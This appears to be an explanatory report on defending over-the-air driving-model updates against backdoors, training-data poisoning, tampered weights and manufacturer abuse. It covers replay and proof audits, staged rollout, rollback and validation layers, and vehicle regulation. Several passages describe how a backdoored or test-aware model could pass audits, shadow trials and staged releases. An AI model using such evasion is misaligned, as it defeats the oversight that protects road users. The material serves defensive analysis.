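The tolerance δ is needed because computers round numbers, and different chips add them in different orders. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Such differences grow over thousands of training steps.

Attackers can exploit the tolerance that verification allows. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues constructed false training histories that passed verification and took less work to produce than real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues found further weaknesses in 2023 and concluded that nobody could yet design a provably robust version, because researchers don't understand well enough how training behaves.

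Exact replay removes the need for a tolerance when comparing weights. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed how a trainer can calculate at higher precision, round at set points in the computation, and record which way it rounded values near a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different GPU can then reproduce the weights bit for bit and only needs to compare hashes. The three researchers did this for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, on three types of GPU.

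A full replay takes at least as much computing as the original training. That is trivial for the AdaptAV prototype, which retrained its detector in 178 seconds, but not for a build that takes 70,000 GPU hours, the figure Tesla gives. Replaying a random sample of training intervals takes less computing but can easily miss a small change. If the trainer falsified one of 100 intervals, an auditor who replayed ten at random would have a 10% chance of catching it.

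Replay also reproduces any harmful choice that the trainer wrote into the record. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoor needs only doctored random numbers, and a replay that starts from the same numbers will produce the same backdoor. The order of the examples matters too. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can damage a model, or plant a backdoor, just by choosing the order in which it sees clean data. The trainer should therefore have no say in either. One solution is to fix the dataset first, then derive the seed from its hash and a public random number that appears afterwards:

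seed = H(dataset hash, public random number)

The seed then determines both the starting numbers and the order of the examples.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

An auditor who replays training needs the data, which a supplier may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. For training, the supplier publishes fingerprints of the dataset and the weights, then proves that the agreed training procedure produces those weights from that dataset. The manufacturer can check the proof without seeing the dataset or the weights.

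A proof of training is quick to check but very slow to produce. *Kaizen*, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published in 2024, produced a proof of 1.63 MB that took 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training had lasted. But producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step on an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. Ten passes through one AdaptAV window of 9,000 images would take 5,625 steps. At Kaizen's speed, the proof would take about 59 days, some 28,000 times as long as the training. This is a rough estimate, because AdaptAV's detector has fewer weights but works on larger images, and newer systems may be faster. For now, such proofs are more plausible for a small final adjustment to a model than for a full training run.

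An attacker can't forge a sound proof without breaking the cryptography behind it. The weak point is the translation of the training procedure into equations. If programmers leave out a condition, a dishonest supplier can run a calculation other than the agreed training that satisfies the remaining equations, and the proof will still pass.

### Honest processing of bad data

None of these methods would detect the attack in *CIS-BA*, which makes a model identify a person holding an umbrella as a stop sign, if the false labels were already in the dataset. The dataset's hash would cover the mislabelled frames along with the others. The training cluster would run the approved program, sign an accurate link and produce a genuine attestation. An auditor who replayed the training would get exactly the same weights, including the backdoor, and a zero-knowledge proof would show only that the supplier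 had trained correctly on that dataset.

Once somebody discovers the false labels, the manufacturer can use the records to find every model trained on those frames and the cars running those models. It can then retrain without the frames. It can also see who signed the labelling step. If the fault lies in the recordings themselves, the manufacturer may be unable to trace anonymous clips, such as those from Tesla's Fleet Learning, to their source.

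## How can a vehicle limit the harm done by a bad model?

Records of how a model was made are useful once somebody has found a fault. Until then, a model with a backdoor or an ordinary mistake arrives with a valid signature, so the car installs it. The manufacturer and the car can still limit the damage without knowing what is wrong with the model.

### Running the new model without letting it drive

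While a new model runs in shadow mode, the old model still drives, and the car can record where their decisions differ. Bhattacharjee and Shi want manufacturers to compare the two models on safety events, obedience to traffic rules, response time and power use before any car acts on the new model's decisions. The car needs enough computing power to run both models at once. This was easy with AdaptAV's small detectors, but a large driving model may use most of the chip's capacity.

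Shadow mode tests a detector better than it tests a planner. Whether a pedestrian is in the picture doesn't depend on which model is driving. But if the new model would have moved the car half a metre to the left, the old model is still steering, so the next image doesn't show the result of that move. Errors that would build up over several seconds of the new model's own steering may therefore not appear.

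If a backdoor's trigger happens to turn up during the trial, the disagreement may expose the backdoor before it can hurt anyone.

### A release to one car in a hundred

Suppose a manufacturer has a million cars, each driving 30 miles a day, and starts a staged rollout with 1% of them:

10,000 cars × 30 miles = 300,000 miles a day

A fault that appears once per 100,000 miles should then show up about three times on the first day. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is

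1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%

The fault is harder to recognise if the old model sometimes makes the same mistake. Suppose the old model brakes for no reason once per 100,000 miles and the new one does so twice as often. If the updated cars drive 300,000 miles on the first day, the manufacturer should expect six events instead of three. An alarm set at seven events would go off by chance on about 3% of days with the old model, and would catch the worse model only 39% of the time. Over a week, the manufacturer should expect 42 events instead of 21. An alarm set at 30 would then catch the worse model about 98% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest comparing updated cars with cars that still run the old version, which also allows for a week of bad weather because it would affect both groups.

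Small fleets collect this evidence slowly. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A first stage with 1% of those cars would have driven about 20,000 miles a week and needed 15 weeks to cover 300,000 miles. To cover that distance in one week, Waymo would have had to put the new software in 15% of its cars.

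The first cars to receive a new model will also reveal a fault only if they drive in the conditions that cause it. A July release gives little evidence of how the model handles snow, however many miles the cars drive. Bhattacharjee and Shi therefore suggest enabling a new model gradually by city, weather and time of day.

None of this exposes a backdoor that has not been triggered. It will cause no events in the first 300,000 miles, and the attacker can wait until every car has the model before triggering it. The stages also depend on the server that assigns updates, which in Uptane is the Director. An intruder who controlled that server could send a newly approved model to the whole fleet on the first day.

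### Genuine updates that went wrong

On 13 November 2023, the electric-car maker Rivian released update 2023.42, and owners who installed it found their central screens blank. According to InsideEVs, the company said someone had sent out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates. Rivian noticed within two hours and cancelled the release, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023). Their drivers could lose the windscreen defrosting controls. Rivian sent a corrected update two days later and had repaired every vehicle by 19 November, with no known crashes.

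In October 2025, a faulty update to plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers could cut power to the wheels while the car was moving. The update changed the software in the telematics box, which connects the car to the mobile network. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), incomplete communication between that box and the processor controlling the hybrid system could make the processor reset, causing the power loss. The US recall covered 24,238 vehicles, and The Car Guide (2025) lists 1,707 in Canada. Customers began reporting the problem on 10 October, but the manufacturer, FCA US, didn't open an investigation until 14 October, the day NHTSA called to pass on more than 200 complaints. FCA US prevented further power losses by changing a setting on its servers while it worked on a permanent repair. It knew of no crashes.

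Neither update changed a driving model. The closest public case is Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025, which was in most of its cars by mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. An older feature was meant to stop the car from blocking buses and emergency vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as an obstruction and drove on, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. The feature had not caused this before the release.

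The first known case came on 22 September, and the last of the 3,067 affected vehicles received the fix 56 days later. Waymo wrote new software instead of returning to the earlier release. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles the fleet drove. The cars must have passed more buses than the police noticed, but a fault this rare could easily have gone undetected in a first stage of 1%. Waymo responded to NHTSA's inquiry into the fix by saying that its cars have received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

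Waymo has also used its control over the fleet to deal with faults it did not trace to a particular release. The table draws on its filings with NHTSA, including *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and on TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

| Fault | Vehicles | Immediate restriction | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Same day, 20 April 2026: no driving where and when such floods were likely | Still in development in May 2026 |
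| Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving in April and May 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, November 2026 | Still in development in late November |
| Mishandled an officer's hand signals when something blocked the view | 4,488 | None described | Finished on 6 November 2026, six months after the crash that revealed it |

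Restricting where the cars drove was much faster than repairing the software, because Waymo didn't need to understand the fault first. The restriction was also more dependable, since closed-lane incidents continued after the June repair. A company that sells cars to the public has less control over them, though it could switch off a driver-assistance feature remotely. Either command has to reach the car, so an attacker who can block the connection can keep the car running a bad model.

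### Two storage slots

Bhattacharjee and Shi describe the checks a car should make before it switches from the old version in one storage slot to the new version in the other. The car confirms that the new files are compatible with its hardware and each other, verifies the signatures, and checks that it has enough power and storage. It then runs quick tests of the model's speed and accuracy. If a test fails, or if measurements after the switch cross a set limit, the car automatically returns to the old version.

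UN Regulation 156 requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version after a failed wireless update, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. But a car can detect a failed installation much more easily than bad driving. The Jeep update apparently installed correctly, and the trouble appeared in another processor, so a rollback system that monitored only the telematics box would not have detected a failure.

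The car also has to restore everything that belongs with the old model, including maps and calibrations, or it may end up with a combination that nobody has tested. In 2025, Waymo changed both its software and its map to fix a fault that had led its cars into gates and chains. According to Bhattacharjee and Shi, Waymo installed the two changes together at its central garage to keep the sensors and software synchronized.

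The spare slot holds only one earlier version. If poisoned clips entered the training set three releases ago, that version probably has the backdoor too. The manufacturer would have to use its training records to find a clean model and send it out again.

### How to keep an old version without helping attackers

Letting a car return to an old model also makes rollback attacks easier. Uptane's release counters block these attacks, but if the car raises its minimum counter as soon as it installs version 42, it can no longer return to version 41 when 42 drives badly.

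One solution is for the car to delay raising the minimum model version it will accept. The car runs version 42 on trial with its minimum still at 41, and raises the minimum to 42 only after, say, two weeks without trouble. An attacker who can make version 42 appear to fail during the trial can force the car back to version 41, but not to an older version such as 37. If version 41 has a dangerous security hole, the manufacturer can order the car to raise the minimum immediately, but the car then can't return to version 41 if version 42 fails.

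Another solution is a signed exception. The manufacturer signs a statement allowing a particular car to install a particular old file, identified by its hash, within a short period. An attacker can't alter the statement or use it on another car. In an Uptane system, the exception has to be authorized by metadata from both repositories, so a thief with only the Director's keys can't issue one.

Toradex, which makes embedded computers and tested Scudo, uses a related method for customers who update devices without an Internet connection. In the support thread *Ability to Downgrade with Offline Updates*, a Toradex engineer explains that the customer needs a newly issued package containing the old software, which the device then installs as an update. The customer was disappointed that users couldn't restore the old software themselves while waiting for the package. A car owner with a bad new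 model would have to wait in the same way.

Version checks can also block genuine updates. In another Toradex thread, *Failed to update Director metadata*, devices refused updates as rollback attempts. According to the engineer, someone had apparently registered used devices again as new ones. The server's version numbers would then restart from the beginning, while the devices still stored higher ones. A workshop that fits a used driving computer to another car could run into this problem, so it needs an authorised way to reset the version record.

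### Checking each planned movement

Returning to an old model takes time, and a car may need protection within a fraction of a second. Waymo has not published the rules of its on-board validation layer, but the simplest possible rule shows how such a layer can check a planned path. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and braking at a rate *a*, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

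to stop. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, *d* is about 18 metres. If a pedestrian stands closer than that in the planned path and the model isn't braking, the layer overrides it. The layer doesn't need to know whether the cause is a backdoor, a poor label or a rounding error.

The layer that checks the planned path can only protect people it detects. In the experiment by Shuai and colleagues, the corrupted world model predicted that an oncoming rider would vanish. A layer that measured distances with lidar could still detect the rider and brake, but one that relied on the world model's prediction would approve the path. Waymo's layer may not be completely independent of its driving model. The company says its foundation model generates "signals for trajectory validation" as well as the paths, and the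 model in the car has a similar structure.

Manufacturers could make the layer more independent by giving it its own sensor data, keeping its program small enough for engineers to review, and updating it rarely and with different signing keys. If the layer arrives in the same package as the model, one corrupted release can replace both.

Waymo considers this kind of protection essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because competitors such as Tesla rely on end-to-end systems. Still, the rest of the software can check a path against a list of objects more easily than it can check a steering command alone.

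Some evidence suggests that the software around a model can compensate for its mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a detector miss its targets more than 70% of the time, yet could still fail to change how the complete system drove. Tracking an object over many frames helps because the system doesn't lose the object after one missed detection. A backdoor that hides the object in every frame would be harder to compensate for.

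A collision check also doesn't enforce most traffic law. Waymo's cars could still detect and avoid people while passing stopped school buses. To prevent this, the layer would have needed a rule about school buses, and engineers can write rules only for situations they have thought of.

### Stopping safely

Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend switching to a conservative controller when the layer keeps rejecting the model's plans. This simpler program might slow the car down, keep it in its lane and look for a place to stop. It must work without the failed model, so it needs its own way to find the lane and nearby obstacles. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but in a car with driver assistance the human can do so if the warning comes early enough.

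The safe choice for a parked vehicle is not to start. According to instructions from the truck maker Volvo (2026), if a wireless update fails critically, the truck blocks its starter until a technician releases it with a diagnostic tool. A moving car has no equally simple option, because stopping in its lane on a freeway may be more dangerous than driving slowly to the next exit.

Stopping is also a common-mode risk. A release that makes every car stop for no reason could block a city's roads and delay ambulances, even if each car follows its safety rules. An attacker might want that result. Staged rollout limits the harm if the fault appears soon after installation, but not if the attacker times the stop for after the whole fleet has updated.

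### When the model changes after installation

The weights a car runs can differ from those in the file it checked, because radiation or a worn component occasionally flips a bit in memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Most flips in a neural network barely matter, but some are severe. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flips in 8-bit integers do less damage, but one can still turn 5 into −123.

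An attacker can ruin a model's accuracy by flipping a few carefully chosen bits in its weights. Rakin, He and Fan showed in 2019 that flipping 13 bits out of 93 million cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 70% to the level of random guessing. A program that lacks permission to write to the weights can still flip their bits by accessing neighbouring memory cells very rapidly, a technique called Rowhammer. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits and usually detects double ones, which prevents most accidental errors and makes attacks harder.

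Someone with physical access to the car's computer can change the stored file instead. Secure boot is the main defence. When the computer starts, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the driving software. This protects the model only if the driving software also checks the weights. If the designers treat weights as ordinary data, an attacker can replace the model without changing any program.

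Secure boot alone accepts old software if its signature is valid. An owner could copy the computer's entire storage today and restore it next year, bringing back the old model and the old version numbers. To prevent this, the car has to store the lowest version number it will accept in a protected counter on the chip that can only increase.

Checking the weights at every start takes little time. At 500 megabytes a second, a computer would hash AdaptAV's 27.6 MB detector in about 0.06 seconds. A hash at start-up doesn't detect later changes in memory, so the car should repeat the check while driving. If it does so once a minute, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour could cover half a mile with altered weights before the next check. The check should run on a separate security processor, because malware that controls the main one could report the expected hash.

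A car may not carry out its model's decisions even if the weights are perfect. Nguyen and colleagues tested small research cars whose neural network predicts a point to steer towards. They assumed that an attacker was already inside the car's software, and changed the predicted point after the network had produced it. The steering swung strongly, while processing time and frame rate barely changed. Checking the model file or the computer's workload would not have detected the attack. The cars moved at no more than two metres per second and had no special defences, so the result is little evidence of how easily someone could do this to a production car. A validation layer could catch the change if it ran on a separate ECU between the driving computer and the steering and brakes, where it would check the commands that arrive.

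## Who checks the manufacturer?

The manufacturer writes the rules of the validation layer, sets the release counters and holds the signing keys, and it can change all of them in its next update. These protections work against outsiders and honest mistakes. If the manufacturer is the adversary, a harmful model arrives with a genuine signature and passes every check on board.

### When the keyholder is the adversary

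A dishonest employee acting alone is the easiest threat to guard against. One engineer can do little if several people must sign a release and different staff sign for training, testing and compiling. But these controls don't stop a decision the company makes as a whole.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their full pollution controls only then. The company admitted that about 11 million cars contained the software. It was effectively a backdoor triggered by the official test, and laboratory tests missed it for years until researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Investigators could eventually find the code responsible, but a driving model trained to behave better under test conditions would contain only weights, with no such code to find.

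A manufacturer may also act against its own customers. In December 2023, the Polish security group Dragon Sector presented evidence that trains built by Newag contained code that stopped them from starting after they had stood in competitors' workshops. Newag denied responsibility.

Governments can also pressure manufacturers. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of iPhone software so that the FBI could guess the passcode of a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret, so employees who received such an order could not lawfully warn anyone.

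Andrew Braddock, a legislator in Canberra, asked the transport minister about a foreign government directing a manufacturer to disable a bus fleet with a mandatory update, according to the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Answer to question on notice*. His question followed a test in Norway.

### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and Akershus, tested two electric buses in 2025 at an isolated site inside a mountain. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from VDL in the Netherlands. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that the company wanted to know whether anyone could use the buses for surveillance or interfere with them remotely.

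The buses' cameras had no Internet connection, so they could not send out pictures. The Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, but the VDL bus could not. Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, which Yutong could reach through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable.

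Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus this way, or that Yutong had tried. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* reproduces a social media post claiming that Yutong could "detonate" its buses, but Ruter reported no such finding. Ruter does mention flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. The platform's provider has since fixed them, and Ruter doesn't say what an attacker could have done with them.

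NHO Transport (2025), the Norwegian bus industry's trade association, objected to the comparison, arguing that a new European bus would have contained many of the same components as the Chinese one. The objection is fair, and the test provides little evidence about how Chinese buses compare with European ones. But the objection doesn't weaken Ruter's findings about the Yutong bus.

Yutong replied that it encrypts its vehicle data, stores it in Germany and uses it only to maintain and improve its vehicles, Fortune (2025) reported. This addresses the concern about spying, but not the concern that the company could stop a bus remotely. Yutong says a remote shutdown is technically impossible, according to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. The company may mean that its present software has no shutdown command, but a manufacturer that can replace the control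 software could add one.

### The British and Danish inquiries

In Britain, Yutong and its dealer Pelican said that Pelican controlled the updates and could install them only by visiting the vehicle, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). The government still investigated. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, writes that the inquiry ended on 3 January 2026 and found, as Ruter had, that disabling the buses was technically possible. However, *Buses* (Lightwood, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, described the investigation as still open on 11 March.

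The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, reported the outcome in a letter on 22 May, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises. England had just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of all its buses but 12% of the electric ones. The vehicle approval agency had found that their update procedures met the government's expectations, which require staff to install updates in a workshop. Alexander considered the risk managed.

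Denmark had more at stake, because Chinese manufacturers had made 420 of the 613 electric buses in daily service for Movia, the Copenhagen region's transport agency, in August 2025. According to Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), the Danish civil-protection agency advised Movia the month before Ruter published its results. The agency knew of no case in which anyone had remotely disabled an electric bus, but it told Movia to consider whether one compromised component, shared by many buses, could allow an attack on the whole fleet.

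Movia then commissioned a risk assessment from the accounting firm EY. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Asian manufacturers generally had lower security standards. EY recommended contracts that require openness about remote access and updates, prompt incident reports, and a way to disconnect functions in a crisis, for example by removing the SIM card.

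### Does the country of origin matter?

Movia's operations chief, Jeppe Gaard, told NBC News that any electric bus or car with online software can in principle be deactivated remotely. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, extend the point to diesel vehicles, since software controls those too. Tjomsland belongs to the Lion Cage project, which shares its name with Ruter's test. Ruter has stressed that its findings concern connected vehicles in general.

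The Norwegian transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) agrees that the weakness exists in all modern buses, but still wants to limit purchases from some countries. Its *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) cites the national security authority, which thinks hostile activity is easier to prepare when nearly the whole supply chain, especially its last stages, is in a country that has no security cooperation with Norway. Without new measures, such countries would supply about 60% of Norway's buses by 2033. The ministry considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on China's own vehicle brands unlikely. Such an attack would also ruin the brands' exports, although that might matter less to a government at war.

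Almost any manufacturer with an over-the-air update system can disable its vehicles, wherever it is based, but whether someone might order it to do so depends on who has power over the company. EY's finding offers some reassurance about outside hackers, but strong security at Yutong would not limit which updates Yutong itself could sign.

The ministry proposes guidance that a substantial share of buses should come from countries Norway cooperates with on security, and that buyers should use several manufacturers. It would also allow exceptions to the zero-emission rule. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). Buying from several manufacturers, whatever their nationality, reduces the common-mode risk because one corrupted release would reach only part of the fleet. However, Movia estimated that European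 buses would add 2.2% to 4.5% to its operators' costs.

The argument has since spread to cars. On 4 November 2026, fourteen members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to investigate the Chinese carmaker BYD as a possible high-risk supplier, according to UA.News' *MEPs ask European Commission to investigate BYD over cyber risks*. BYD denies that China has access to data from its European cars.

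### What the rules ask of a model update

Most vehicle rules require the manufacturer to guard the update channel and an authority to check that it has a process for doing so.

| Rule | What it requires of a model update | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | The manufacturer assesses and reduces risks, including staff who misuse their access, stolen signing keys and software altered before the update begins | All new cars in the EU since July 2024; Britain introduced it in November 2025 |
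| UN Regulation 156, software updates | The manufacturer protects the update from tampering, records what it changes and whether it affects the vehicle's approval, and informs the user | As above |
| ISO 24089, update engineering | The company plans, tests, documents and monitors each update campaign | Voluntary, published in 2023 |
| China's GB 44495 and GB 44496 | The vehicle checks that the update is authentic and unaltered, and the user confirms before installation | New vehicle types since January 2026; types approved earlier from January 2028 |
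| China's notices on driver assistance and updates | The company files each update with the industry ministry and gets permission to add or change automated driving functions | Issued from 2021 onwards, and tightened in February 2025 |
| US Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles | No connectivity or automated driving software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control | Software from model year 2027; connectivity hardware from model year 2030 |

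Regulation 155 covers dishonest employees but relies on their employer to stop them. An authority certifies the manufacturer's security process for up to three years and does not examine each machine-learning model. ISO 24089 gives engineers a common way of organising software updates, but a company can follow it perfectly and still ship a model with a backdoor.

China intervenes earlier. In April 2025, Reuters reported that the industry ministry had told carmakers not to test and improve driver assistance through updates to customers' cars without approval. This restricts retraining loops that use customers' cars as a test fleet. It also gives the government a say in which models reach the road, so it does not reassure buyers abroad who fear that government.

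The US rule is the only one in the table that treats the manufacturer or supplier as a possible adversary. However, it defines automated driving to include only systems that can drive without constant human supervision. A Chinese supplier's driver-assistance model could therefore fall outside that part of the rule, though the car's connectivity software would still be covered. The rule also excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, such as city buses. It exempts software developed before 17 March 2026, but only until a company under Chinese or Russian control alters it. If such a company keeps retraining a model, the exemption would end with the first new version.

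### When is a retrained model a new system?

Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer gives approved software an identification number for each regulation the software affects. It must change the number when an update leads to an extension of the approval or to a new one. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update has that effect. The authority can check that decision later from the manufacturer's records, perhaps after the model has been installed in cars.

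Tesla's FSD (Supervised) shows why checking the manufacturer is difficult. European rules on driver assistance did not permit everything the system does, so Tesla applied through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, for an exemption under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which covers new technology that does not fit existing rules. The applicant has to supply test results and show that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. The national authority can then grant a provisional national approval, which other EU countries may choose to recognise. Approval for the whole EU requires authorisation from the European Commission.

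Article 39 has no special provision for models that change through retraining, so the general rules on approvals apply. These rules cover the vehicle type as described in the manufacturer's information package. The manufacturer must report any change to what the package describes. The authority then either records a revision or, if the change requires more tests, requires an extension of the approval.

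Whether Tesla must report a retrained model depends on how the approval package describes it. If the package lists only the system's functions, sensors and operating limits, Tesla could replace every weight without changing the description, and a system that drives very differently could keep the old approval. If the package includes a hash of the weights, Tesla would have to report every retraining, which could overwhelm the authority with paperwork.

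The United States has no such approval step for ordinary cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect appears later.

Medical device regulation offers a middle course. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they intend to make and the tests each new version must pass. They can then release any version that stays within the plan without a new application. A vehicle authority could do the same for driving models, with a fixed set of tests and some secret ones that it runs itself. It could require a new approval when a model drives in new conditions, gains a function or does worse on any important group of scenes. This would probably catch careless retraining, but a manufacturer that wanted to deceive the authority could still hide a backdoor that the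 tests miss.

### A second signature from outside

One way to reduce the manufacturer's power is to make the car require two signatures on each model *m*, one from the manufacturer M and one from an outside body O:

Verify(*pk*_M, *H(m)*, σ_M) = true and Verify(*pk*_O, *H(m)*, σ_O) = true

The outside body could be an approval authority, a testing company or, for buses, a group of operators. Before signing an update, it could check the training records, run its own scenarios and confirm that the manufacturer is offering the same file to everyone. The last check matters because a government that wanted to harm one person would probably order an update for one car. If cars refused files that weren't in a public log, the log could also expose such an update afterwards.

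The outside body would also have to sign changes to the Root keys, or the manufacturer could replace that body's key. Even then, the manufacturer writes the program that checks the signatures and could have built in a way around the check. A second signature therefore protects best against a company that was honest when it built the car and came under pressure later. It also adds a risk, because a government with power over the outside body could block a repair by forcing it to withhold its signature.

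The main cost is delay. Suppose a fault causes one injury crash per 10 million miles in a fleet of a million cars that each drive 30 miles a day. The fleet covers 30 million miles a day, so a week's review of the repair would cost

3 crashes a day × 7 days = 21 crashes

If a corrupted release would cause 10,000 crashes, a week's review of an urgent fix justifies the delay only if its chance of stopping that release is more than 0.21%, or about one in 480. For an ordinary monthly release with no urgent fault to fix, a week's delay does very little harm.

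That suggests a slow route for routine releases and a fast one for emergencies, but an attacker would then call every release an emergency. The fast route could be limited to commands that switch off a driver-assistance feature or restrict where it works, as Waymo did when it stopped its cars from driving where floods were likely. New weights would wait for the second signature. This compromise has a flaw for city buses, because Ruter fears an order to stop driving, so emergency commands should not be able to reach the motor.

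### Asking the owner or cutting the connection

Owner consent adds less protection than it appears to, because nobody can judge a model's weights from a message on a screen, even though Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to tell users what an update is for. Owners who postpone an update give others time to discover problems with it, but they also drive longer with known faults. A bus operator can make better use of consent by trying the release in a few buses first.

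Operators can also control the connection themselves. Ruter found that the Yutong bus's systems were only loosely integrated, with a single route between the outside world and its critical functions. It is therefore building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. But Breivik and Tjomsland point out that the manufacturer encrypts the updates and controls the process, so Ruter may be able to detect and hold an update without knowing what it does.

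Removing the SIM card is also less certain to cut a vehicle off from remote signals than some reports suggested. Ruter's test never demonstrated that this works, according to Breivik and Tjomsland, and the project planned to test it in autumn 2026. A vehicle may still receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, or through a second SIM built into a chip.

Some Finnish operators have already disconnected their Yutong buses. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that these operators lose remote diagnostics and may have trouble with warranty repairs. A disconnected bus also misses security fixes, as it would in a freeze attack.

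Britain's workshop-only updates avoid part of this problem because the buses still get their fixes. If each installation took half an hour, technicians could update 600 buses in 300 working hours, so this approach is far more practical for a bus company than for a carmaker with a million private customers. The operator controls when the model changes, but the technician installs whatever file the manufacturer has signed, even if the model contains a backdoor triggered by a certain date or road sign.

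Future buses will be harder to isolate. Ruter compares the functions of today's buses to those of a 2016 car and expects the risk to grow with driver assistance and automation. An operator can put a firewall in front of a battery controller that rarely needs new software, but a driving model that depends on frequent retraining needs a regular connection for updates.
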